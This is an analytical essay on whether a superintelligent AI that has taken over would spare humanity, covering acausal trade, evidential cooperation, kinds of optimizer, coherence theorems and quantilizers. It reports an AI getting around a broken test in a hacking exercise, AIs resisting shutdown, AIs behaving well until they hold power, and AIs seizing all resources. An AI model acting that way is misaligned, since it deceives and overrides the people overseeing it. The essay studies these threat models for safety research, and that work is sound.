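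Trade across branches also requires the AI to predict accurately what distant humans would do. One commenter noted that it may not yet be able to do this during and just after its takeover, when sparing people would set it back the most. If those humans know that its early choices don't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward those choices. A binding promise made by humans before the takeover might help, because the AI could read it.

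### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

An AI might also spare people because its choice would be evidence about what other agents do. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can affect the other, but each can be sure the other will make the same choice. An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, so both copies would cooperate if they followed it, whereas they would defect under causal decision theory.

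Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, extends this reasoning from copies to agents that reason in similar ways. A large enough universe contains many such agents. For example, one AI might want paperclips, while another, in a region the first will never reach, has makers who taught it to want every evolved species to survive. The distant AI could make some paperclips, and the paperclip AI could spare humanity. If they reason alike, the paperclip AI can take its own decision to spare people as evidence that the distant AI is making paperclips. The paperclip AI then gains paperclips, even though it will never see them.

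Suppose that there are *n* such agents, that a concession by each is worth *v* to the AI, and that its own choice to cooperate raises its estimate of the chance of each concession by *r*. It then spares people if

*nrv* > *g* − *k*.

If there are a trillion agents, each makes a concession worth 10⁻¹⁵, and *r* is one in a thousand, then the left side is a millionth, a thousand times the billionth given up. But nobody knows *n* or *r*, and *r* could be close to zero for minds with very different origins. The agents might also settle on a compromise that gives humans nothing, since an AI can cooperate with other AIs without caring about anyone's makers. Humans benefit only if some of these agents value the survival of beings like humans. An evidential reasoner might also take ruthlessness as good news, if it thought that ruthless agents were more likely to survive an encounter with others.

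Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said that ECL seems enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilization. Soares answered that ECL had seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he looked at it closely. Neither defended his view in that exchange.

### Which AIs these offers could influence

All four mechanisms could work on a world optimizer that is indifferent to people, but trade between branches and ECL work only if it also has a suitable decision theory. An AI that considers only the effects of its actions could still try to impress aliens or sell people to them. It could also accept Matolcsi's simulation offer, because if it is in a simulation, its choice causes the operators to reward it.

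A powerful AI might not have one of the other decision theories. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that these theories may maximize expected utility as they calculate it, without helping the agents that follow them acquire more material resources. Competition and training therefore might not favour them. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the first AI to take over will use something like causal decision theory, which is partly why he keeps the simulations in his plan.

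An AI that acts on the possibility that it is in a simulation might be too easy to influence. Anyone with enough resources could simulate it and demand something different, and some commenters expected it to lose everything to these simulators. A victorious AI could also simulate its own early life and reward the copies that ignored human wishes. Matolcsi hopes the AI will think of a successful humanity first, and so protect Earth before it makes any worse bargains.

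The AI's goal also matters. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, suggests that a paperclip maximizer might have no interest in acausal trade because it values only the paperclips it has made itself. It might also give little weight to the idea that it lives in a simulation. He therefore proposes that designers give an AI a goal that makes it want to trade, as a fallback in case they fail to give it good values.

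Bostrom describes giving the AI a "porous value", such as wanting a small object, which he calls a cookie, to exist in as many distant parts of the universe as possible. The cookie might be a one-megabyte data file. Other superintelligences could make it using almost no resources, and in return our AI would let them influence what it does. They may know nothing about the individual people on Earth, but any that cared about species that build AIs could use their influence to have our AI look after its makers.

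In his example, the AI maximizes

*U* = *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂),

where *U*₁ is the number of paperclips, *U*₂ is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that make a cookie, and *γ* is 0.1. (He adds a tiny further term so that the AI still wants cookies if it has no paperclips.) If it controls 10¹¹ galaxies and trade would raise *U*₂ from zero to 1 percent, the bracket grows by a thousandth, so the AI would give up about a thousandth of its galaxies, or 10⁸. Bostrom writes 10⁹, which seems to be a slip. He then supposes that the aliens get only 1 percent of this surplus, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values make up 1 percent of their motives. He arrives at a thousand galaxies for humanity, and the corrected figure is a hundred.

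Even a hundred galaxies would be far more than people need to survive. But somebody has to build the porous value into the AI, and distant superintelligences have to guess what the cookie is. An AI also has no reason to give up resources for cookies that others would make anyway. Bostrom suggests that the AI should count only cookies made to trade with it, which would be even harder to program.

### Whether the payers would want to pay

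Soares argues that successful humans would have better uses for their resources. If they gave half a universe to paperclips so that an AI elsewhere would give half a universe to human flourishing, they would gain only as much flourishing as they could have had by keeping their own half. He also guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because people gain from being together.

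Matolcsi accepts that the exchange is bad for a total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live and would rather fill ten planets than save one. But many people care much more about whether everyone on Earth dies than about whether humanity has a few more planets among billions of galaxies. They could give up planets from their own share without needing anyone else to agree.

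The humans might feel differently once they were safe. One commenter compared their promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult who had solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would probably do it. The AI also doesn't need to be sure that the humans will keep their word. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will, *a* falls by half, which makes little difference when the offer is ten times what it needs to be.

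Successful humans could also simulate many possible worlds, find people who are about to be killed and bring them into their own world, instead of paying an AI in another branch to spare them. Soares thinks they might well prefer this, since they wouldn't have to spend resources on dealing with the AI. Those who count a faithful copy as the same person would consider this a rescue. But the original people would still die, because the AI would receive nothing for sparing them.

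### Competing bidders

Agents other than humans could also offer our AI trades. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if ours turns one planet into staples. If that offer is better than the humans' offer, our AI has no reason to keep Earth for humans.

Matolcsi answers that humans should be hard to outbid for Earth. If both branches have the same weight, an AI that values all planets equally would not give up two planets to get one. Humans might give up many, because they have a special interest in Earth. They also need only a tiny part of what the AI controls, so it could accept their bid and still sell staples made from other planets.

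A bidder with a special interest in humans is more dangerous. Such bidders may want different things, and the winning bid may be for stored copies of humans or a zoo. Soares expects such sales to lead to something strange more often than something nice. He notes that people who say they would buy doomed aliens and teach them the meaning of friendship don't usually add that they would do it only if the aliens would have done the same for them. Aliens who bought humans might likewise be acting on a whim rather than under an agreement, and humans would then get whatever those aliens wanted for them.

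Some of these bids are compatible. A brain can be copied, so the AI could sell records to one buyer and still leave the original people alone if another paid the extra cost of keeping them alive. But if one bidder wanted people to live freely and another offered more to have them changed or confined, the AI could not satisfy both, and an indifferent AI would take the higher offer.

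## The case that intelligence does not imply optimizing the world

An AI that trades with people, cares slightly about them or accepts payment to spare them must already want something from the world. In a 2024 LessWrong thread about whether AIs would be "slightly nice" to humans, the commenter lsusr objected that an intelligent system need not want anything from the world. lsusr compared asking whether an AI is nice to asking whether the fundamental theorem of algebra is blue. There are also many kinds of AI, so no single answer could fit them all.

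Raemon, who had started the thread, replied that he didn't mean "nice" in the everyday sense. He was asking whether a superintelligent system in control of the solar system would spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on beings too weak to trade with it, if it gained nothing directly by doing so. He thought this question did not depend on what sort of mind the AI has. lsusr answered that the new wording still conflated an intelligent system with an optimizer, and traced the mistake to Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition. Another participant, jmh, agreed and wondered why people assume that a superintelligence would want what humans want, or even see the same things as resources.

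### The shortest-program machine

lsusr's example is a computer that takes a number and usually returns the shortest program that prints it. lsusr calls this machine undeniably superintelligent, but says it isn't a world optimizer at all.

Finding the shortest program that outputs a given number is harder than it sounds. The first million digits of pi look random, but a few lines of code can calculate them. Any data can be written as a number. If the number encodes centuries of observations of the planets, the shortest program for it would probably contain something like the law of gravitation, because calculating the planets' positions takes less code than listing them. A machine that could find such programs would be making scientific discoveries.

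The machine can succeed only "usually", because no program can find the shortest program for every number. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that checks each number in turn and prints the first one that no program under a billion characters can print. If the second program were itself under a billion characters, this would be a contradiction, because it would print a number that no program of its length can print.

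But succeeding for most numbers would not take much intelligence. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than *n* bits. So fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. For nearly all numbers, a program that spells out the number is close to the shortest possible. lsusr's machine is impressive only if it also succeeds on the rare numbers that have a hidden pattern.

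Even then, its abilities may be too narrow for it to count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. It couldn't negotiate a treaty unless somebody found a way to turn negotiation into a problem about short programs. The example still shows that a system can have extraordinary ability without having preferences about the world. The machine ranks only programs, by their length. More computing power would help it find better answers, but it doesn't rank actions, such as seizing a power station, that might get it that power.

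Raemon's question is about an AI that controls the solar system, which this machine doesn't. Even if people connected it to all the solar system's factories, it would still only return programs, and what happened to Earth would depend on what those people had set the factories to do. So lsusr is right that the question doesn't apply to every superintelligence. But it does apply to any system that controls resources and chooses how to spend them, whatever its design. An AI that had taken control of the solar system by its own efforts would almost certainly be such a system.

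### Four things called optimizers

Some of the confusion arises because people use "optimizer" for at least four different things. One is a problem-solver, such as lsusr's machine or a program that finds the best timetable for a school. It searches over answers and stops when it returns one.

Another example is an agent with a local or finite task, such as an autopilot that lands an aircraft. Unlike a problem-solver, it acts on the world directly, but its criterion covers one aircraft and one runway, and its task ends when the aircraft stops. *All of lsusr's Comments + Replies* describes two obvious ways an intelligence can be non-consequentialist, meaning it doesn't choose actions by their overall consequences. One is to be local in the physicist's sense, responding only to its immediate surroundings. An autopilot that responded only to its own aircraft and runway would have no use for the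 rest of the Sun's light.

But a finite task does not guarantee modest behaviour. Bostrom's AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips never stopped checking its count. Likewise, an autopilot that maximized its chance of a safe landing might try to clear the sky of all other aircraft. To stay within its task, the autopilot needs a limit on what it may do and a standard of success that it can fully meet, such as a 99.999 percent chance of landing safely.

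A world optimizer, such as an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, could always use another star's worth of matter.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization much more broadly. An optimizing system, in his definition, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. He calls the larger set the basin of attraction. A ball in a bowl qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if someone pushes it. A tree also qualifies, because it grows towards the same general form from many starting conditions and can replace a lost branch. A satellite does not, because after a push it stays in a different orbit.

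Flint's definition doesn't require a mind, a plan or a representation of the goal. It counts the whole system as the optimizer, so when people build a house, the system includes the builders, the bricks and the house. A ball in a bowl fits this definition but not the stricter one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, so a system can be an optimizer in Flint's sense without being capable of showing mercy to weaker beings.

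Researchers have no agreed way to tell from the outside whether a system is really an agent or can only be described as optimizing. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* calls this something of an open research question, but says that a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target from different starting points and despite obstacles. By this test, the Go program AlphaGo is a strong optimizer, because it tries to win from any position. A language model that has only learned to predict text is a weaker one, because a different prompt can send it in a completely different direction.

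It would be more useful to tell whether a system is an optimizer by inspecting its mechanism. In a retrospective comment on *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, the commenter knew of no definition that makes this possible. Another comment suggests that when some quantity is much higher than it would be without a system, this shows that the system is downstream from an optimizer, as a bottle cap is from its designer.

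### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how strongly a process optimizes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a set of possible outcomes, a way of weighting them and a ranking from worst to best. If *p* is the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, its optimization power in bits is

log₂(1 / *p*).

An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, and each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and an outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

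Systems with the same score in bits can affect the world very differently. A chess program that chooses the best of 1,024 positions scores 10 bits, and so does an AI that brings the universe into the best 1,024th of its possible states. A ball that rolls to the lowest square centimetre of a 1,024-square-centimetre bowl also scores 10 bits, if we rank the places in the bowl by height. The AI might destroy Earth to get its score, while the chess program and the ball could get theirs without affecting anyone.

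A higher score does not make a process more dangerous either. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. A machine that puts a shuffled pack into one particular order therefore scores about 226 bits, far more than the AI in the example scored by rearranging the universe.

The same action can also score differently depending on which outcomes we compare it with. A program that picks the best of 1,024 school timetables and prints it scores 10 bits if the outcomes are the timetables. If the outcomes are all the possible arrangements of the printer's atoms, only a tiny share of them contain that timetable, so the score is enormous even though the program has done nothing more.

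Yudkowsky was mainly interested in processes that steer the future, so by outcomes he usually meant possible futures. He distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but humans can learn to build both. This definition excludes the ball and the card-sorting machine, but it does not clearly exclude lsusr's machine, which could find patterns in data from any field while ranking only programs. A system could therefore have a broad range of abilities without having a criterion that covers the whole world.

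### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon made a related objection in a 2021 paper. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). According to Häggström, they reduce the usual case for existential risk from AI to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

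Müller and Cannon argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. In the first, it means general intelligence, which includes every human cognitive ability, and in the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. An AI needs only instrumental intelligence to turn the world into paperclips. But a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything, including ethics, so Müller and Cannon expect it to realize that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and to change its goal.

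They illustrate this with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. The usual argument assumes the AI could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it could not also work out that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. It seems arbitrary to them that the AI should have the first kind of thought but not the second.

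Häggström replies that the AI could consider the ethical claims but might not accept them. A more intelligent mind is better at rejecting falsehoods, such as the claim that the Moon consists of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer Go victories, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false when the number of victories stays the same. If it means more suffering, the AI may agree with the claim and not care.

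Like Omohundro, Häggström expects an AI that reflected on its goal to keep that goal in most situations. A paperclip maximizer would adopt a new goal only if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer rewrites its own goal. The maximizer accepts because that leads to more paperclips.

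Häggström admits that this reasoning fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel any agent who knew them to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads AIs towards one of several stable goals. Designers would then have to start an AI close enough to a good goal.

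Even a morally perfect AI might not spare us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests that if we had a choice, we might let it do this with almost the whole accessible universe and keep only the Milky Way, about one galaxy in a hundred billion. At Ord's rate, an AI that could reach all those galaxies would lose more than that by delaying its expansion for a month.

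Häggström's reply is convincing if the AI already has a final goal about the world, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence must have one. He defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts towards achieving and describes the Go player as an agent that wants to win as many games as possible, which makes it like Omohundro's chess-playing robot. But a program that only ranks moves on a Go board doesn't need ethical insight to leave people alone.

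Häggström argues that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of an aspect of it that would not serve some goal. lsusr could accept this, since finding short programs serves a goal in some sense, but that goal concerns programs rather than the world. Müller and Cannon expect greater intelligence to improve an AI's goals, whereas lsusr argues that a superintelligent machine might have no goals for the world. Häggström's arguments count against Müller and Cannon's claim but not against lsusr's.

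### Superintelligent services without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how a whole economy might use superintelligent systems that are not world optimizers. He calls his proposal comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a particular task with limited time and resources and then delivers a result. Together, the services could do any work people wanted, including developing new services.

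Drexler begins with how researchers already develop AI. They collect data, design a system, train it and test it. AI can automate these tasks one by one until it does nearly all the work, and each improvement speeds up the next. In Drexler's account, this produces the rapid progress that other writers expect from a self-improving AI, without any single system having to rewrite itself or want to become more capable. The improvement happens across many separate tools, as it does in other industries.

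A group designing a vaccine, for example, could ask one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to check the predictions for mistakes. People would choose which molecule to test. Each service might be far better at its job than any human without having a plan for the world after the vaccine. Developers could also train the services separately and use some to check others, which would make it harder for the services to cooperate against their users.

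Drexler claims that people can have the benefits of superintelligence without superintelligent agents. He doesn't claim that such agents are impossible or that nobody will build them. His proposal depends heavily on a separate question, whether competition and training would push developers towards agents anyway.

If his proposal worked, whoever directed the services would control the resources. Most people might still be weak, but their survival would depend on other human beings, as it did for the peoples whose treatment Hume described. Limits on each service would not necessarily limit the economy as a whole. Suppose every order for a new factory is a finite task, but each completed factory earns its owner enough to order two more. The number of factories then keeps doubling, although that is not the goal of any service. The economy as a whole might be an optimizing system in Flint's sense,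 moving towards a planet covered in factories. It could make Earth uninhabitable even if no AI ever compared the value of human lives with the value of sunlight.

A powerful system can therefore kill people without being a world optimizer. But of the four kinds of optimizer, only the world optimizer fits the argument that an indifferent AI would take everything, however small the gain.

| Kind of optimizer | Example | Does the question of sparing the weak arise? | What would answer it |
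|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solver | A machine that finds the shortest program for a number | No, because it ranks only answers | What the people who use its answers decide to do |
| Agent with a local or finite task | An autopilot landing one aircraft | Only for those whom its task could affect | The limits on the task, and whether the agent stops when the result is good enough |
| World optimizer | An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible | Yes, for everyone within its reach | Whether it cares about the weak, or gains more by sparing them than by taking what they use |
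| Physical process that reaches a narrow set of states | A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl | No, because nothing makes a choice, though the process may still kill people | Where the process leads, and whether anyone can stop or redirect it |

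## Whether high capability makes any design a world optimizer

Raemon thought his question didn't depend on what sort of mind the AI has. He would be right if every design became a world optimizer once it was capable enough. lsusr's shortest-program machine is a counterexample in principle, because getting better at finding programs would not give it a use for sunlight. Yudkowsky makes a more practical claim, that the AIs companies build, or the AIs those AIs build, will include at least one world optimizer. He has several reasons, and some could hold even if others fail.

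### Tenacity and search

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has no emotions, but it fights for every pawn. Yudkowsky says this is because it searches for lines of play that lead to a win, and losing a pawn usually makes a win less likely. Someone could build a version that gave its opponent a pawn or two once it was sure of winning, but he thinks it would be no simpler to build. He expects the same tenacity from AIs that solve hard problems by trying, noticing their mistakes and trying again. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which found a way around a broken test in a hacking exercise instead of giving up.

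A commenter on the essay replied that gentler play is sometimes simpler to get. In the board game Hex, two players take turns claiming cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program HexHex learned the game from a reward for winning, with no bonus for winning quickly. Its developers found that it often doesn't take the shortest route once it is sure to win. When they penalized long routes, the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse.

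*Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) reports the same behaviour in a different Hex program, which uses the AlphaZero method of combining a neural network with search. The program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, however long the game takes. In one position it could have won immediately, but in most of 100 trials its search favoured a move that won a turn later. From another winning position, it used more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 games. It rated most of the available moves there above 0.98, so the ratings gave little basis for choosing between them. MoHex, an older program, finishes quickly because its programmers gave it a rule for connecting its pieces when it has a winning position.

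Stockfish and the Hex programs all search, but they score positions differently. Stockfish's score keeps rising as its advantage grows, and it ranks a quick checkmate above a slow one. The Hex programs' score has a ceiling, and near that ceiling more effort adds almost nothing. A program that searches will keep pursuing whatever raises its score, but the score may still have a ceiling.

However, the Hex programs' slack doesn't help their opponents. HexHex still wins, and its developers report that some people think it is playing mean. An AI that had reached its maximum score might rank a plan that spared Earth equal to one that destroyed it, and any trivial difference could then determine which it chose.

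Another commenter pointed out that a player who only wanted to capture three of Stockfish's pawns could easily do so, because Stockfish will give up pawns for a better chance of winning. Someone replied that Stockfish would then win, so the pawns would be worth having only to a player who didn't mind losing everything else. Humans would be in a similar position if an AI let them keep their sunlight only until it had won.

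### Selection for ambitious AIs

Yudkowsky also argues that market pressure would keep companies from settling for an easygoing AI, however any particular AI works. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. AI companies advertise that they will cure cancer and ageing, and he doubts that an easygoing AI could do either. If OpenAI did stop at an easygoing AI, he argues, Meta or one of a dozen startups would keep going. Similarly, some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, don't.

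He also distrusts apparent modesty. A clever person may seem to have no wish to rule the universe, but they have never had the chance, so their behaviour so far is weak evidence of what they would do with that chance. The same is true of an AI that has never been able to take over.

Persistence at a task is different from a preference about the universe, though. A company that sells cancer drugs profits from an AI that works tirelessly until it finds a new drug, but gains nothing if the AI then tries to capture the rest of the Sun's light. The chess program Stockfish is as persistent as any program, but none of its moves could stop someone from unplugging the computer. An AI that runs laboratories and orders equipment is less reassuring, because it can also acquire money and computers, and it may keep acquiring them until the drug is finished.

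Grace argues that the market also selects against maximizers. If an AI that maximizes a slightly wrong goal would eventually do something terrible, then weaker AIs of the same kind should do many slightly harmful things first, and customers would notice. Employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. So she expects the most profitable AI to be far from a full maximizer, though still closer to one than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others. She imagines an AI that makes strategic plans and forecasts for Walmart but never builds nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behaviour its designers gave it.

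Her argument works only if the faults appear while they are still small. An AI that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise would sell as well as one that always behaves well.

Even if most AIs had modest ambitions, a single more ambitious one might end up with most of the resources. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of all resources and doubles them every year, while the other AIs hold the remaining 99 percent and don't grow. After seven years, it has more than all the others combined. But the others have a reason to stop it, since an AI that wants only a few gigawatts would lose them if another took all the sunlight. If they acted together at the start, they would have 99 times its resources. But they might not notice it in time, or they might protect only their own power stations and leave people unprotected.

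Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Such a conflict could make even AIs with modest goals seize whatever they could, because each would need enough power to protect the little it wanted. They would behave like world optimizers until one of them won or they made peace. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he doesn't particularly expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano thinks it could.

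### Satisficers that build maximizers

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough by its criterion, but this may not make it safe to give one a great deal of power. Yudkowsky argues that satisficing wouldn't be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI might not keep the trait when it redesigned itself or built a successor. Building an expected utility maximizer, an AI that always picks the action with the highest average score, would usually meet the satisficer's criterion too. He compares the AI to a lazy person, for whom the easiest option might be to build hard-working genies to serve him.

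This shows that a satisficer may build a maximizer, but not that it must. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 90 out of 100. Doing the job itself would score 92, asking people for help would score 95, and building a maximizer would score 99.9. All three plans are acceptable, and the AI doesn't treat 99.9 as better than 92, so its choice depends on some further rule, such as taking the first acceptable plan it finds.

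A design that only permits the AI to build a maximizer could still be dangerous if the AI makes many decisions. If one in every thousand acceptable plans involves building a maximizer, and the AI picks among acceptable plans at random, it has a more than 99 percent chance of building one within 5,000 decisions. It probably couldn't undo the mistake, because a maximizer would have reason to resist being switched off, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot.

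Designers could make a lazy AI less likely to build a maximizer by adding a second requirement, such as a limit on the energy a plan may use or a ban on building new agents. The AI might also reject the plan if it considered the risk that a maximizer with a slightly different goal would do badly by the AI's own standard. But if that standard is too high, the AI won't stay lazy. In the example, building a maximizer is the only acceptable plan if the required score is 99.9.

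### Finite goals with unlimited effort

Bostrom's AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips never finishes checking them. To see why a finite goal can use unlimited resources, suppose that another AI maximizes the probability that it has made 100 paperclips. It makes them, counts them and is 99 percent sure. If each recount halves its remaining doubt, recount number *m* raises the probability of success by

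0.01 / 2*ᵐ*.

This amount shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. After ten recounts, the AI's doubt is about one in 100,000, and an eleventh would still reduce it. When counting stops being useful, the AI can build better instruments, look for errors in its own memory or defend the paperclips against thieves, all of which use energy. So *g*, its gain from taking what humans use, is above zero, even though it has no use for a 101st paperclip.

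The problem arises because the AI maximizes a probability that can always get closer to 1. If it stopped once it was 99.99 percent sure, it would need only seven recounts. It would also stop if its goal included a penalty for each check. With a penalty equal to a millionth of the value of success, it would stop after thirteen recounts. But the designers would have to penalize the right things. If they penalized only energy use, the AI might look for a way of checking that used little energy, even if it did a lot of damage.

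Rounding might also stop it. In the standard 64-bit number format, a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, so an AI that stored its confidence this way would see no gain after 48 recounts. This protection is fragile, because if the AI instead stored the probability that it was wrong, it could represent values down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and would have a reason to make roughly a thousand recounts.

### One unbounded preference among many

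Real training might produce an AI with many goals that nobody chose. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that the AI's utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, has a hundred pieces. He thinks a piece that covers the AI's whole picture of the world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. So the AI could probably score slightly higher on at least one piece by using one more erg, a very small unit of energy. That would be enough to give it a reason to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy.

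The chance that at least one piece is unbounded depends on the chance for each piece. With about 100 independent pieces, it is over 99 percent if each has a 5 percent chance of being unbounded, but only about 1 percent if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Nobody has measured the chance per piece for any AI.

The claim about simplicity is also open to doubt, because an AI need not contain a utility function at all. Grace describes a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough of them, it might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make the house tidier. Giving this robot a goal that covered the whole world would require additional machinery. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning was producing something more like this robot than like a utility maximizer, though she acknowledged that people were not worried about the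 systems of that time.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes something about how the pieces combine. Suppose that the AI adds them up:

*U* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀.

If 99 pieces have reached their limits and the last has none, more resources still raise the total. But suppose instead that the AI judges an outcome by whichever piece does worst:

*U* = min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*₁₀₀).

Once the lowest piece has reached its limit, extra energy can't raise *U*. An AI could also give some pieces a veto. If one piece forbade killing people, the AI could reject a plan that killed them, however much the plan raised the other 99. Or each piece might control its own share of the AI's resources, as in Christiano's picture of a mind as an economy of smaller agents. The unbounded piece would then start with only its share, although it might acquire more from pieces that had already reached their limits.

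Christiano suspects that most minds lack very coherent and simple preferences, and he would add that a hundred assorted preferences are more likely to include one about people. If the AI adds up its preferences, one unbounded preference is enough to make *g* positive, but another could make *w*, the value it gives to human survival, positive too. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports the premise that the AI is a world optimizer, but not the premise that it is indifferent.

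### Coherence theorems

Some people argue that any capable agent will become a utility maximizer because inconsistent agents lose what they value. The standard example is the money pump. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to exchange what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The AI then has A again but is three cents poorer, and after a thousand rounds it has lost $30.

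In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. One condition, transitivity, rules out cycles like the one above. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The remaining conditions concern gambles. People who use the theorem to predict AI behavior add that an agent that violates the conditions can end up worse off by its own standards, and that a capable agent would not let this happen.

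Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the theorem rules out far less than it seems to. A utility function can score whole histories of the universe. If a robot does nothing but twitch, we can give a score of 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others, and the robot then maximizes its utility. The same method works for any behaviour. Even the AI in the money pump is coherent if it enjoys swapping things and considers a cent a fair price for each swap. To conclude that a coherent AI would build a Dyson swarm, we must also assume that its utility depends on outcomes that more energy would help to produce. Shah accepts that AIs may well pursue goals for other reasons, for instance because people build them to.

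An AI that manages a factory needs fairly consistent preferences about money and machines. If it kept paying to swap the same two machines back and forth, its owners would retrain or replace it. But they would be correcting its preferences about the factory, and would have no reason to give it new ones about other planets. Coherence requires very little, since the shortest-program machine's ranking of programs by length is already transitive and complete.

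The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid losing out. Imagine someone who has no preference between a week in Rome and a week in Kyoto, and still has none if the week in Rome comes with an extra $50. Their preferences are incomplete, because if they were indifferent between the two cities, the extra $50 would make them prefer Rome. They could lose $50 by exchanging Rome and the money for Kyoto, then exchanging Kyoto for Rome alone. But they can avoid this, and keep their incomplete preferences, by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. They would then refuse the second exchange.

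John Wentworth and David Lorell replied the same year that such an agent could sometimes do better by committing in advance to a way of settling these choices, perhaps at random. It would then act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences for safety, because an AI with no preference between being shut down early or late would not spend resources on preventing shutdown. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained simple agents on small grids to choose randomly between shorter and longer runs while still pursuing their goal effectively within each. These agents were far too simple to redesign themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a superintelligence would keep such gaps in its preferences.

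Grace adds that an incoherent agent may fail when it tries to repair itself. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and it now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, so the cycle remains. She thinks failed repairs like this are probably rarer than successful ones. More broadly, she argues that pressure towards coherence has finite strength. How quickly it would change a particular AI, and how much change would be dangerous, are empirical questions that no theorem settles.

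### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design meant to optimize only mildly. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human worker, would choose each possible action. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they would achieve its goal. It keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by probability, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. If *q* is one in a thousand, the result should be roughly as good as the best of a thousand attempts by the worker.

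The random choice limits how much harm the quantilizer can do. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. So for any kind of harm, as long as its cost is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1 / *q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

If the worker would cause a catastrophe once in a billion actions and *q* is one in a thousand, the quantilizer causes one at most once in a million actions. This limit holds even if its designers don't know in advance what the catastrophe would be. It also applies to the action of building a maximizer, which the quantilizer would rarely take if the worker would almost never take it. A maximizer has no such limit, because it takes the highest-ranking action even if no human would ever have chosen it.

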